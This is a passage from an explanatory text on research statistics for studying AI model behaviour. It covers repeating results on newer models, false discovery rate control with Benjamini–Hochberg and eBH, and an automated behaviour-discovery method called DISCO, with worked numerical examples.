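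Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one configuration, so a researcher who waits for a better model and then searches again gains little protection. She could also register several plans privately and report the one that works. If each had a 27% chance of success, as in the diaries, three independent plans would give her a 61% chance of at least one success. Registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicates or eventually making every plan public.

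To check that the protocol did not also suppress real effects, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often. The next model detected the effect about as often as a repeat with the same model. They conclude from the overlapping intervals that there is no detectable loss of power, but a non-significant difference without an equivalence margin does not exclude a modest loss.

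The median wait was only about ten days for a plan registered on a random day in the study period. The eligibility rule needs more care, because an outsider must be able to decide whether any new release qualifies. It should also cover what happens if the model can't do the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, gave no usable results on the diaries, and the registered rules excluded it.

When the model is the object of study, a failure on the next model may reflect a real difference between the two. The food diaries have a correct answer that does not depend on the model, but models can differ in how readily they agree with false statements. Our researcher should therefore use the next model to test a wider claim, and repeat the original model alongside it.

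### False discovery rate control in automated searches

Instead of starting with one effect, some researchers have an AI agent propose and test many hypotheses about a model's behaviour, and want a list of those that hold. The Bonferroni correction is often too strict for this, because it limits the chance of even one false discovery in the list. A more lenient standard is the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported discoveries that are false. If there are no discoveries, the share counts as zero.

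Without a correction, the share of significant results that are false can be high. Suppose our researcher tests her prompt on ten models and it works in only one. With 61% power and tests at the 5% level, she would average 0.61 true discoveries and 0.45 false ones per study, so over many such studies about 42% of her significant results would be false.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate for independent tests. To hold that rate at 5%, a researcher with ten p-values sorts them from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.005, the second with 0.010, the third with 0.015 and so on up to 0.05. She then finds the last p-value that is at or below its limit, and counts that result and all those before it as discoveries. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.035 and 0.041, and the rest are above 0.1. She would claim five discoveries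 without correction, three with this procedure and one with Bonferroni.

An agent's hypotheses often overlap, so their tests are not independent. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* uses a version called eBH, which works with e-values and remains valid however the tests depend on each other. If K is the maximum number of hypotheses and α the permitted rate, eBH accepts the k hypotheses with the largest e-values, for the largest k that satisfies

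k × (k-th largest e-value) / K ≥ 1/α

With ten hypotheses and a permitted rate of 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of 100, but five discoveries need only 20 each.

The Google DeepMind team tried this on five tasks. In one, the agent looked for dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. In another, it looked for situations in which an image generator draws too many right-handed people. Nobody had a list of the true behaviours, so the team retested each claimed discovery with 100 new queries. When the agents relied on their own judgement, without a statistical test, the estimated false discovery rates ranged from about 40% to 95%.

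The team then used half of each agent's budget to find hypotheses and half to test them with new queries, and applied eBH. The average false discovery rate fell to around the 10% target, though it was higher on some tasks. The number of true discoveries also fell, by 36% on average.

Part of that loss arises because the maximum K has to be fixed in advance. If an agent may test 100 hypotheses but tests only 40, the requirement is 2.5 times as strict as it would be for 40. The team's own method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. Results could influence that number in ways that would break the guarantee, so the standard version of DISCO shows the agent only a rough category for the evidence on each earlier hypothesis when it chooses what to test next. DISCO also stops testing a hypothesis after a fixed number of rounds or once the evidence is strong enough. It made more true discoveries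 than the other methods with the same guarantee.

The guarantee covers the average share of false items in complete lists. A researcher who picks out the most surprising item has made a new selection, and the chance that this item is false may be well above 10%, so she should test it again before reporting it alone. The team also warns that a discovery may not hold for prompts generated differently from the agent's, so each item is still a narrow claim about one model.
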